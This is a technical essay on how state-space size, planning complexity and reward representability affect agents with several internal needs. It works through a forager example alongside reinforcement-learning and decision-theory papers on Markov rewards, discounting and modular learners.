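An effect this large would matter for insurance and saving. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be healthy or ill next year, and can move spending between the two cases at a fair price. Her utility is the logarithm of her spending if she is healthy, and *s* times that logarithm if she is ill. Leaving medical bills aside, her best plan is to spend *s* times as much when ill as when healthy. If illness didn't affect the value of spending, *s* would be 1 and she should insure herself fully. If illness reduced that value by 10%, she should plan to spend 90% as much when ill, and if it reduced it by 25%, only 75% as much.

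## How fast the domain grows and what it costs

The forager has one need, so its extended state takes only seven values. An animal that also regulates water, salt and temperature has a much larger domain, and so does an agent whose utility depends on its whole history. How much this matters depends on how the utility function is used, because a function that takes little memory to store can still require a lot of computation to plan with.

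### Counting histories and states

If the forager starts at a known energy level, there are 2 possible histories after one step, 1,024 after 10 steps and about 1.07 billion after 30. A utility function with no structure needs a separate number for each history. A planner that works with energy needs one value for each energy level at each step, so 30 steps take at most 7 × 30 = 210 values.

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the method behind Haskell's planning recursion, to exploit this difference. The classical approach was to list every feasible sequence of decisions and pick the best. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) attributed that approach's "price of excessive dimensionality" to a demand for too much information. An agent doesn't need to know its later decisions now if it has a rule for choosing from whatever state it reaches. The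 forager can therefore evaluate two actions for each of 210 entries instead of comparing a billion plans.

Planning over states instead of histories keeps the domain from growing exponentially with time, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each additional need with seven levels multiplies the number of states by 7.

| Needs | Extended states |
|---|---|
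| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 16,807 |
| 12 | about 13.8 billion |

Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in a 1957 book. Measuring each need at twice as many levels doubles the table for one need but multiplies the table for five needs by 32.

Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, gave the general formula of *M*^*N* entries for *N* variables with *M* values each. Three variables with 100 values each need a million entries, which was more than computers of the time could handle. A million numbers now fit into about 8 megabytes, and 16,807 states are easy to handle. But a computer with a thousand times as much memory can handle only three more needs, since four more would multiply the table's size by 2,401.

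### Four different costs

Suppose a forager has five needs. At each step it can serve one need or rest, so it has six actions. Someone who wants to use its utility function may have to store it, ask a person for it, plan with it, or let the agent learn from experience. The table compares what these tasks require when every state is treated separately and when utility is a sum of five functions, one for each need.

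| Task | Every state separate | Utility adds up across needs |
|---|---|---|
| Store the utility | 16,807 numbers | 35 numbers |
| Ask a person for it | 16,805 questions | 29 questions |
| Plan with it | 16,807 values per time step | usually still 16,807 |
| Learn the value of each action | 100,842 values | depends on the learner |

Storage grows with the number of states only if the utility has no pattern. If the utility is a sum, storage grows with the number of variables, at seven numbers for each need. Other formulas are also short. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function is not a sum, because thirst can reduce the value of a meal, but five set points and two exponents specify it completely.

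The number of questions a person must answer grows the same way, but people reach their limit much sooner than computers do. Suppose we fix the utilities of the best and worst states and ask for a break-even probability for each of the others. One need takes five questions. Five needs take 16,805, or 280 hours at one question a minute. Doing the same for every 30-step history would take over 2,000 years. If the utility adds up across needs, 29 questions are enough, five for each need and four about their relative weights. But we can't check that assumption from those 29 answers alone.

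Watching someone's behaviour has the same problem as asking questions. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) note in *HIRL* that it is usually impractical to observe enough behaviour to learn a reward function exactly. Researchers therefore assume a formula with a limited number of parameters and estimate those.

An agent that learns by trial and error and keeps a separate value for each action in each state has to try all 100,842 combinations at least once, and more often if the results vary. An animal may not need to try them all. People can predict when they will be hungry, so Yoshida and colleagues suggest that an agent might already know how its internal state changes and have to learn only about the outside world. This would reduce the experience the agent needs, but it would still have to plan over just as many states.

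An agent that acquires a new need may also be unable to use what it already knows. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024) reports simulations in which an agent learned to act in a two-dimensional world and then moved to a changed one. When the new world was a larger version of the old one, an agent with its knowledge intact relearned its policy in 8.35 seconds of computation, while an agent with scrambled knowledge took 73.05 seconds. When the new world had a third dimension, the times were 6.70 and 6.78 seconds, so the old knowledge gave no detectable benefit. The simulations tested only one learning method in a small world. A learner that knew the new dimension was irrelevant to some of its old tasks could presumably have reused more of its knowledge.

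### How hard planning is in the worst case

*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) gives how much computation policy iteration takes. This standard planning algorithm alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it wherever a different action would do better. With *N* states and *M* actions, evaluation takes on the order of *N*³ arithmetic steps and improvement *MN*². These figures are 343 and 98 for the original forager, and about 4.7 trillion and 1.7 billion for the forager with five needs.

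Those figures cover the case where every action can lead to every state. Each of the forager's actions has only one result in a given state, so a planner looks up only 6 × 16,807 = 100,842 next states in each round of improvement. The amount of computation also depends on the algorithm. Littman and colleagues describe a family of problems on which a version of policy iteration that corrects one state at a time goes through 2^(*N*/2 − 2) policies before it finds the best one. That is 8 policies for 10 states and over 8 million for 50. Correcting all states together avoids this exponential growth when the discount factor is fixed.

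Complexity theory studies how fast the computation needed to solve a problem must grow with the problem's size, whatever the algorithm. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) found that this growth depends on what the agent can observe.

- If the agent observes the state exactly, planning is P-complete. An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But it is among the hardest such problems, so splitting the work among many processors probably won't make it very fast.
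- If the agent observes the state only partly, planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and even less likely than the NP-complete problems to have a polynomial-time solution.
- If the agent observes nothing, planning is NP-complete. It has to commit to a sequence of actions in advance, which leaves fewer kinds of plan to consider than when it can respond to clues.

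When states are observed, "polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of a full table of states. That table grows exponentially with the number of needs, while a short description of the forager, such as "five needs, seven levels each, and these effects of each action", grows much more slowly. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the table can therefore be exponential in the length of the description.

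In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues analyzed many combinations of policy type and description. The resulting problems range from ones that parallel computers solve easily to ones that need exponential memory. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), they prove that for very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This result applies to compact descriptions in general, so the problem may still be tractable for a particular animal whose needs interact in a convenient way.

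### When the forager cannot read its own energy

So far the forager has sensed its energy exactly, but animals have to estimate their internal states from signals in the body, as Yoshida and colleagues point out.

Suppose the forager thinks it is equally likely to be at energy 1 or 4. A meal takes it to 3 or 6, and a rest takes it to 0 or 3. Its expected distance from the set point of 3 is 1.5 whichever it chooses. If it knew its level, it could reach the set point, so a reliable signal would be worth 1.5 units of distance for this decision.

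Such a forager has to plan over beliefs, each of which is a list of seven probabilities, one for each energy level. After each action it shifts the probabilities according to the action's effects, and after each signal it raises the probabilities of the levels that make the signal likely. The belief replaces the history of actions and signals, just as energy replaced the history of meals. There are infinitely many possible beliefs. Rounding every probability to the nearest tenth reduces them to 8,008, and rounding to the nearest hundredth leaves about 1.7 billion.

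Acting can also reduce uncertainty. Even with no signals, the forager can find out its energy by eating three times in a row, because every starting level then leads to 6. Three rests after that bring it down to 3. But if it started at 3, its distances over these six steps add up to 11, compared with 4 under the best plan for a forager that knew its energy. A planner has to weigh losses like this against the value of knowing the state, which it never has to do when the state is visible.

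Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that there is probably no efficient way to carry out the best policy in a partly observed problem, no matter how much computation the designer does beforehand. An animal or a robot therefore needs an approximation, such as acting on the most likely energy level. This works well when the estimate is nearly certain but badly when the level is equally likely to be 1 or 4.

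### Factored models and needs that compete

A factored model stores what each variable depends on, instead of one large table. Suppose that, in the forager with five needs, the next level of each need depends only on its current level and whether the action serves that need. The model then has 7 × 2 = 14 entries for each need, or 70 in total, compared with 100,842 in a table of all states and actions.

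The model is compact, but the values a planner computes from it may not have a compact description. Suppose the original forager also has a hydration level, which, like energy, runs from 0 to 6 with a set point of 3. Eating raises energy by 2 and lowers hydration by 1, drinking does the opposite, and resting lowers both by 1. If both levels are at 3 and two steps are left, the lowest possible total distance from the set point over those steps is 2 for each level alone. For both together it is 5, which is more than the sum of 4. A level can reach a total of 2 only by falling to 2 and then rising to 4, and both levels can't do this because the forager cannot eat and drink in the same step.

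The planning row in the table of costs still shows 16,807 because the needs compete for the forager's next action, even though the utility adds up across needs and the body's dynamics are separate for each need. A planner that ignores this competition will overestimate the utility it can achieve.

In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) avoid the full table by planning trips. Their example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. It can drink at a lake, and it needs a key to get through a mountain door. For each useful place on the map, the planner computes a policy for getting there and the probability of arriving after each number of steps. It then predicts the badger's hydration separately, from the length of the trip.

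Suppose a forager has energy 5 and hydration 2, with a bush three steps away and a lake one step away. Both levels fall by 1 with every step, and level 0 is fatal. The trip to the bush would leave the forager with energy 2, but its hydration would reach 0 on the way, so the planner rules out that trip and sends it to the lake. The planner doesn't need a new route for every combination of energy and hydration. On a map of 100 places with five needs, the full table has 1,680,700 states, while planning a route to each of the five resources takes five problems with 100 states each.

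Ringstrom and Schrater prove that this separation is exact under certain conditions. The important condition for the forager is that its actions on the way must have the same effect on its internal state whichever route it takes. If walking uphill used more energy than walking downhill, the planner would have to divide the map into regions and treat each border crossing as an event. The definition of a goal also can't depend on the forager's internal levels, although the limits it must not cross can.

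They also change the agent's objective. Their planner maximises the probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint, and among equally good policies it chooses the fastest. This suits an animal that mainly has to avoid dying. But the planner has no reward function, so a forager that would rather be one unit from its set point than two would need an added way of comparing safe trips. The planner must also still search over sequences of trips, and there are almost 10 million sequences of ten trips among five places.

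### Progress flags in place of a history

When an agent has to reach several sub-goals in order, the only part of its past that usually matters to it is which sub-goals it has reached. Krishnan and colleagues therefore give the agent *k* flags, one for each sub-goal, and switch each flag on when the agent reaches that sub-goal. The flags add *k* bits to the state description however long the agent has been acting, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

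The number of states can still double with every flag, as it did with every food a forager might have tried. With seven energy levels and a flag for each of ten errands, there could be 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 extended states. If the errands have a fixed order, only 11 patterns of flags occur, so 77 states are enough.

Parallel parking is one test case. The car has to pull up beside the space and then back in, so it may need to do different things at the same position depending on which stage it has reached. A flag records the stage. The method inferred the sub-goals from demonstrations and built rewards around them. With these rewards, a simulated car reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer steps than with a standard method of inferring rewards. When the car couldn't sense its own velocity, only the sub-goal method, of the two, reached 80%.

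The flags are enough because Krishnan and colleagues assume that success depends only on reaching the sub-goals in order. A forager that also cared how long each errand took, or how hungry it got on the way, would need more memory.

### Approximating the values

A planner can also replace the table with a formula that approximates its values. Bellman and Dreyfus wanted to use more computing time, which was expensive, to avoid needing memory that, in their words, "does not exist". They used sums of polynomials and stored only the coefficients. For five variables with 100 values each, a full grid has 10 billion entries, while polynomials up to degree 5 need 252 coefficients and those up to degree 10 need 3,003.

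They tested the idea on a problem with one variable, where they could also compute the values on a grid. After six rounds, the two sets of values differed by less than 0.015 at every listed point, on a scale that ran from 0 to almost 9. The test doesn't show how well the method works with five variables, where the savings are.

A short formula is accurate only if the values follow a simple pattern, and the forager's seven values with one step left (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2) don't. The only polynomial of degree 6 or less that passes through them all has seven coefficients, so it takes as many numbers to store as the table.

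Neural networks can fit more complicated shapes and learn from experience which features of the state matter. Yoshida and colleagues list agents that learned to regulate their internal states from camera images, using continuous movements. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same approach to eating over long periods. None of these agents could have used a table, because even one small image has more possible values than any computer could store. However, a network is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It learns from the states it visits and may behave strangely in others.

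### One learner for all needs, or one for each

A designer can also divide the learning among several networks, one for each need. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares such a modular agent with one that uses a single network for all the needs.

Both agents lived in a grid world with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. Each agent had four internal levels, one for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. At each step an agent moved one cell in one of four directions. Each level then rose by the amount of its resource in the new cell and fell by 0.004. The resources never ran out, but the task was difficult because an agent standing next to one resource was running low on the others. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn during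 it.

The single network received the resource amounts in the 3 × 3 block of cells around the agent and all four internal levels. It estimated a value for each of the four moves. Its reward was the fall in drive, using Keramati and Gutkin's formula with exponents *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, which received the same inputs but were each rewarded for only one need. The agent added up the four networks' values for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

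The modular agent looks like Wentworth's committee, but its members have no vetoes. A strong preference from one network can outweigh weaker ones from the other three.

Before comparing the agents, Dulberg and colleagues checked that the single network could do the task. Ten such networks, averaged over the last 1,000 steps, came close to each set point tested. The researchers then used a discount factor of 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single network.

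One comparison varied how long the agents explored. They began by always moving at random, and the probability of a random move then fell steadily to 1% over anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with more exploration. The modular agent did about equally well in every case, and with only one step it matched or beat the best single networks.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the needs themselves make the modular agent explore. When the network for water exploits what it has learned and steers the agent to water, the other three networks gain new experience from what the agent encounters along the way.

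In the other comparison, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the agents' lives, at step 15,000, and left it there. This was far above any level the agents had experienced. The 50 modular agents kept their other three levels near the set point. The 50 single-network agents, which had also taken longer to stabilise initially, lost control of those levels and did not clearly recover.

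In a later, fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) simulated agents in a variety of environments, some of which changed over time, and increased the number of needs. Modular agents again explored without being told to, coped better with change, and continued to regulate themselves well as the number of needs grew. Based on supporting analysis, the researchers attributed the modular agents' success to their exploration and more efficient internal representation.

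### Is this a cost of dimension?

In the 2022 experiment, each of the modular agent's networks received all four internal levels, as the single network did, and the two agents had the same number of parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the modular agent had a smaller domain. If we divide each level into seven intervals and assume a grid of 11 × 11 cells, a table for this task would have about 1.16 million entries. In 30,000 steps, an agent could visit at most 2.6% of them. Both agents therefore had to generalise from a small sample of states, and the modular agent generalised better.

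Part of its advantage came from being compared with a single network that explored by moving at random, which is a poor way to find four distant resources. A single network can explore in other ways. Yoshida and colleagues mention that designers could give an agent that regulates its needs rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, and a single network with such rewards would be a stronger baseline.

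The two agents also had slightly different goals. With these exponents, each module's drive is the square of its own deviation, so the modular agent in effect tries to reduce the sum of the squares. The single network's drive is the square root of the sum of fourth powers, which gives more weight to the largest deviation. Suppose an agent with two needs can be either 2 units off on both, or 2.5 units off on one and exactly right on the other. The modules' drives add up to 8 in the first case and 6.25 in the second, so the modular agent prefers the second. The single network's drive is about 5.66 in the first case and 6.25 in the second, so it prefers the first. Dulberg and colleagues scored the agents by the plain sum of deviations, which is 4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the modular agent's preferred case scores better here.

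The formula matters even more when one level is stuck at 20, because that level is then 15 units from its set point. Suppose the other three are each 1 unit off. Correcting one of them would have earned the single network a reward of √3 − √2 ≈ 0.32 before the disturbance, when the fourth need was satisfied. Afterwards it earns √50,628 − √50,627 ≈ 0.002, about 140 times less. The module for the corrected need gets a reward of 1 either way. The single network faced an unfamiliar input and also lost nearly all of its reward for looking after the other needs, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each problem contributed to its failure. Giving the single network the sum of the modules' rewards would separate the two effects.

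The modular agent has its own weakness. In standard Q-learning, each network's estimate of a move's value assumes that the same network alone will choose the next move. Take the forager with energy and hydration both at 3 and two steps left. If it rests, the energy module's estimate assumes it will eat next, while the hydration module's assumes it will drink next, so together they predict a total distance of 4. They correctly predict 5 for eating now. The forager would therefore choose to rest, though the true total is 5 for both moves. The mistake is harmless here because the totals are equal, but it could do harm in a world where needs compete more sharply. A discount factor of 0.5 limits the problem because it halves the weight of each further step.

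Other results suggest that network design can matter even without competing needs. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) trained agents on a navigation task where they had to estimate the state from incomplete information. Agents with separate, specialised modules learned more accurate beliefs and more efficient movements than agents with less specialised modules. However, a single learner can also handle several needs. Laurencon and colleagues deliberately used one for their two-resource task, although two needs are too few to test whether this approach would scale.

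The 2022 results are better evidence about how to train a network than about how much harder learning becomes as the domain grows. The 2023 study comes closer to measuring that difficulty because it varied the number of needs. But the increase it found is for a certain kind of learner, and a better learner might reduce it.

Splitting an agent into parts shrinks the domain if each part receives only its own variables, but each part then lacks information about the others. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (2014) describes a robot with 12 joints in its arms and torso. With three positions for each joint, it has 531,441 possible postures, which the researchers considered too many for one learner. They used three learners instead, one for each arm and one for the torso, and the torso learner had only 27 postures. But whether a hand hits the table depends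 on the torso as well as the arm, and the arm learners had no information about the torso. Each learner's problem was much smaller but only partly observed, and partly observed problems are much harder to solve exactly.

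## When a utility over histories can be written as a sum of rewards

Dynamic programming and Q-learning assume that an agent's utility is a sum of rewards, one for each step. Specifying such a utility for the forager takes only a discount factor and 14 rewards, one for each action at each energy level, instead of a separate number for every history. But some preferences over histories can't be written as a sum of rewards, and others can be only after the state is extended.

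### What additivity assumes

A utility function over histories is additively separable over time if it is a sum with one term per step, and each term depends only on what happens at that step:

*u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ) = *v*₁(*x*₁) + *v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *v*ₜ(*x*ₜ).

A discounted sum of Markov rewards is a special case in which each *x* is a state-action pair and the terms are *r*(*x*₁), γ*r*(*x*₂), γ²*r*(*x*₃) and so on, with the same function *r* throughout.

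A taste for variety breaks separability. Suppose a forager eats two meals, each of berries or roots, and gets a utility of 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Any additive utility would satisfy

*u*(berries, roots) + *u*(roots, berries) = *u*(berries, berries) + *u*(roots, roots),

because both sides contain the same four terms. For this forager the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. It prefers a coin toss between the two varied menus to a coin toss between the two monotonous ones, even though both tosses make each food equally likely at each meal.

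Adding the last food eaten to the state makes the utility a sum of rewards again. The reward is 1 for a second meal that differs from that food and 0 otherwise. Whether a utility function is separable in this way therefore depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

Adding up rewards also gives the zero point a meaning that it lacks in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, compares a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a short life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage should change nothing, but it gives the short life the higher total, 8 to −11. The problem arises whenever a decision affects how many stages there will be.

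If energy 0 were fatal, adding a constant to every reward could change what the forager should do. Suppose it is at energy 1, its reward is minus its distance from the set point, and there is no discounting. Resting kills it at once, for a total of −3. If it could otherwise live for six more steps, with a best possible total of −4, it should rest and starve. Adding 3 to every reward changes the totals to 0 and 14, so it should eat.

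Schwarz concludes that utility belongs to the whole sequence of stages and may not split into a utility for each stage. A defender of rewards can reply that the designer should choose the zero point with care, and that discounting limits the total value of a long, dull life. At γ = 0.9, an endless run of stages worth 1 each has a total value of only 10. But neither reply helps someone whose preferences between whole lives can't be represented by a sum of rewards.

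### Paying everything at the end

If rewards can depend on the whole history, they can reproduce any utility function over finite histories. The simplest way is to give zero reward until the last step, then a reward equal to the utility of the whole history. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proves a more general equivalence in *Utility versus Reward function*. He converts rewards into a utility by adding them up along each history. To convert a utility into rewards, he fixes a reference policy and sets the reward at each step to the change in the agent's expected utility, assuming it follows that policy from then on.

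For the forager that likes variety, let the reference policy be "always eat berries". If the forager follows this policy from the first meal, it eats berries at both meals and its utility is 0.

| First meal | Reward | Second meal | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| berries | 0 | berries | 0 | 0 |
| berries | 0 | roots | 1 | 1 |
| roots | 1 | berries | 0 | 1 |
| roots | 1 | roots | −1 | 0 |

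The totals match the utilities, but eating roots at the second meal gives a reward of 1 after berries and −1 after roots, so the state has to record the first meal. If all the reward comes at the last step instead, the state at that step has to contain whatever the utility depends on and also show that it is the last step. The forager that wants its afternoon to repeat its morning would still need to remember the whole morning at noon.

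In an example from a comment under Armstrong's post, one world contains happier people than another, but the only way to reach it is to kill everyone and replace them. An agent whose utility depends only on the final world would kill and replace them. The reply is that utility can depend on the entire history of states, so reaching the happier world by killing can have a different value from starting there.

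With an infinite horizon, there is no last step at which to give the reward. Any bounded, discounted reward function still gives a bounded utility function, but Armstrong shows that his construction for turning a utility function into rewards can fail. Suppose the forager gets a utility of 1 if its energy never reaches 0, and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy is "always rest", the expected utility under that policy is 0 after every history, so all the rewards are 0 and the forager has no reason to eat.

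A better reference policy, such as "eat at energy 2 or below", solves this case. The forager then loses 1 when its energy first reaches 0. But if the agent discounts rewards, the penalty has to grow with time so that its discounted value stays at 1. At γ = 0.9, a failure after 50 steps needs a penalty of about 194. This illustrates another of Armstrong's results, that a bounded utility function may require unbounded rewards.

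Some utility functions can't be written as a sum of rewards, whatever reference policy is used. Suppose the forager's utility is 1 if it eats infinitely many meals and 0 if it eats finitely many, and suppose that some rewards add up to this utility on every history. The forager eats until its running total of rewards passes 2/3, which must happen because eating forever would bring the total to 1. It then rests until the total falls below 1/3, which must happen because resting forever would bring the total to 0. If it keeps alternating, it eats infinitely many meals, so its rewards should add up to 1, but the running total never converges. Therefore no such rewards exist, regardless of how they are discounted or how much the agent remembers.

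### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Designers usually want a Markov reward on the states they already have. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when one exists. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. The task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. All of them should be optimal, and every other policy should be worse.
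- A partial ordering of policies, which might mark some as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid.
- A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under twenty".

For each form, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Going left, right, up or down forever should each be optimal, and nothing else should be. The position does not show which way the agent has been going, so the reward cannot depend on whether it has turned.

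Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. The taste for variety has the same structure. If the states are "first meal" and "second meal", any reward function that makes both varied menus optimal also makes both monotonous menus optimal.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

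1. List the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. For each acceptable or fringe policy, compute how often it can expect to visit each state, discounting later visits. Its value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that there are none.

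In the two-meal example, both monotonous menus are on the fringe. If each varied menu has value *v*, each monotonous menu can be worth at most *v* − ε. But the two monotonous menus together must be worth as much as the two varied ones, so 2*v* ≤ 2*v* − 2ε. This means ε cannot be positive, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task, provided the rewards can be any real numbers. If the designer can use only a limited set of reward values, the problem is NP-hard.

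Some failures disappear if acceptable policies can differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose the forager may eat anything except roots twice. No reward makes the other three menus equally good and better than roots twice, but a reward of 1 for each meal of berries gives them values of 2, 1 and 1, and roots twice a value of 0.

To see how common failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, Markov rewards could not express every set, and the share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. A more practical worry is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so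 whoever designs the reward has to know which environment the agent will be in.

### The axiom that gives Markov rewards

While Abel and colleagues start from tasks and look for rewards, Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between lotteries over histories and find the condition those preferences must meet. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already allow a reward that depends on the past. When step *t* follows history *h*, the reward is the increase in utility, *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*). Computing it may require remembering the whole history.

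Their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, removes that dependence. Let *t*·*A* be the lottery *A* with the same extra step *t* placed before every history in it. The axiom requires a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 for each step *t*, such that for all lotteries *A* and *B* the agent is indifferent between two mixtures:

- *t*·*A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and *B* otherwise
- *t*·*B* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and *A* otherwise.

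If we set the expected utilities of the mixtures equal and multiply by 1 + γ(*t*), we get

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. Let *B* be the empty history, with utility 0, and write *r*(*t*) for the utility of step *t* alone. The equation becomes *u*(*t*·*A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*A*), and applying it repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

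The hungry forager breaks the fifth axiom if its history records only meals and rests. Suppose it starts at energy 3. After a meal it is at 5 and prefers to rest, and after a rest it is at 2 and prefers to eat. The utility of eating next minus the utility of resting next is therefore negative after the meal and positive after the rest, so the two differences can't both be non-negative multiples of the same number, as the axiom requires. If the history also records energy, eating at 5 and eating at 2 are different steps with their own rewards, and so are resting at 5 and resting at 2. The axiom then holds, with minus the distance from the set point as the reward. This is the same move to extended states that resolved the original reversal of preferences.

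Even with an extended state, some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards. Suppose a forager wants as many berries as possible, subject to a risk of death of at most 10%. A safe bush yields one berry, and a richer bush yields three with a 20% risk, so the forager prefers the safe bush. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether it visits the bush it chose or stays at home, which yields nothing and carries no risk. Choosing the rich bush now yields 1.5 berries on average at a 10% risk, while choosing the safe bush yields half a berry, so the forager prefers the rich bush. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside their theorem, because these goals have no utility function over histories to break into rewards.

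The theorem also lets the discount factor vary from step to step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had shown that a constant factor is too restrictive. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Pitis assigned utilities to seven routes and tried to reproduce them with one reward for each move and a constant discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit five of the routes gave the other two routes values of −30 and −20, in the wrong order. No other constant factor below 1 corrects the order.

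Pitis derives a formula like that of Bowling and colleagues from seven axioms of his own. In his version, the discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. He also proves that for any constant discount factor below 1, some Markov reward gives the best policy and its value correctly. Such a reward can still rank imperfect policies wrongly, as the cliff example shows. This matters because an agent that is still learning, or can't compute the best policy, has to choose among imperfect ones.

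### Work, play and two discount factors

An agent can also need memory even when each of its goals has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that either works or plays at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted rewards from play to its discounted rewards from work.

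| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It puts off work forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

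Pitis proves that this problem is general. If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, then no method of combining goals on the original states can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The preferences for each goal, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are dynamically consistent, so the agent ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will rank them tomorrow.
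- If every goal is indifferent between two options, the combined preferences are too.
- The method works for any set of goals, and each goal makes a difference to the result.

The proof uses a theorem of John Harsanyi to show that, under the first and third conditions, the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights everywhere. Moving an option one step into the future multiplies a difference in play by 0.5 and a difference in work by 0.9. Dynamic consistency requires a single factor for the combined value of everything that follows that step, and with fixed weights that factor would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9. If all the goals have the same discount factor, there is no contradiction and a Markov reward is enough.

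Pitis fixes this by letting the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor and divides it by a common factor for the combined agent. The extended state needs only one extra number per goal, however long the history. In the example, if both weights start at 1 and the common factor is 1, play has a weight of 0.5 tomorrow and work has 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

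We can see the same thing by looking at each step from the standpoint of the first day.

| Step | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| The day after | 0.125 | 0.243 |

This utility is additively separable over time, but a Markov reward on the original state can't represent it. Such a reward has to use the same balance between the goals every day, and here the balance changes from day to day. Since both discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so adding a clock to the state would work equally well. If the discount factors depended on states or actions, a clock would not be enough.

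The repair also lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis is uneasy about this because later selves, or later generations, may have preferences of their own. One compromise is to reset the weights every *N* steps, but in this example the agent would then play once in every *N* steps. Another, which he calls historical discounting, blends the inherited weights with the current ones at each step, so the first day's influence fades. If the inherited weights count for enough in the blend, the agent still plays once and then works. The theorem doesn't settle how much influence earlier preferences should have, which is a question about values.

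An agent with several bodily needs can have the same problem. Suppose a forager values comfort with a discount factor of 0.5 and its winter fat reserves with a discount factor of 0.9. If it adds the two discounted values afresh each day, it may keep postponing food storage until tomorrow. Including its present temperature and fat level in the extended state wouldn't prevent this, because the state must also include the weights on the two values.

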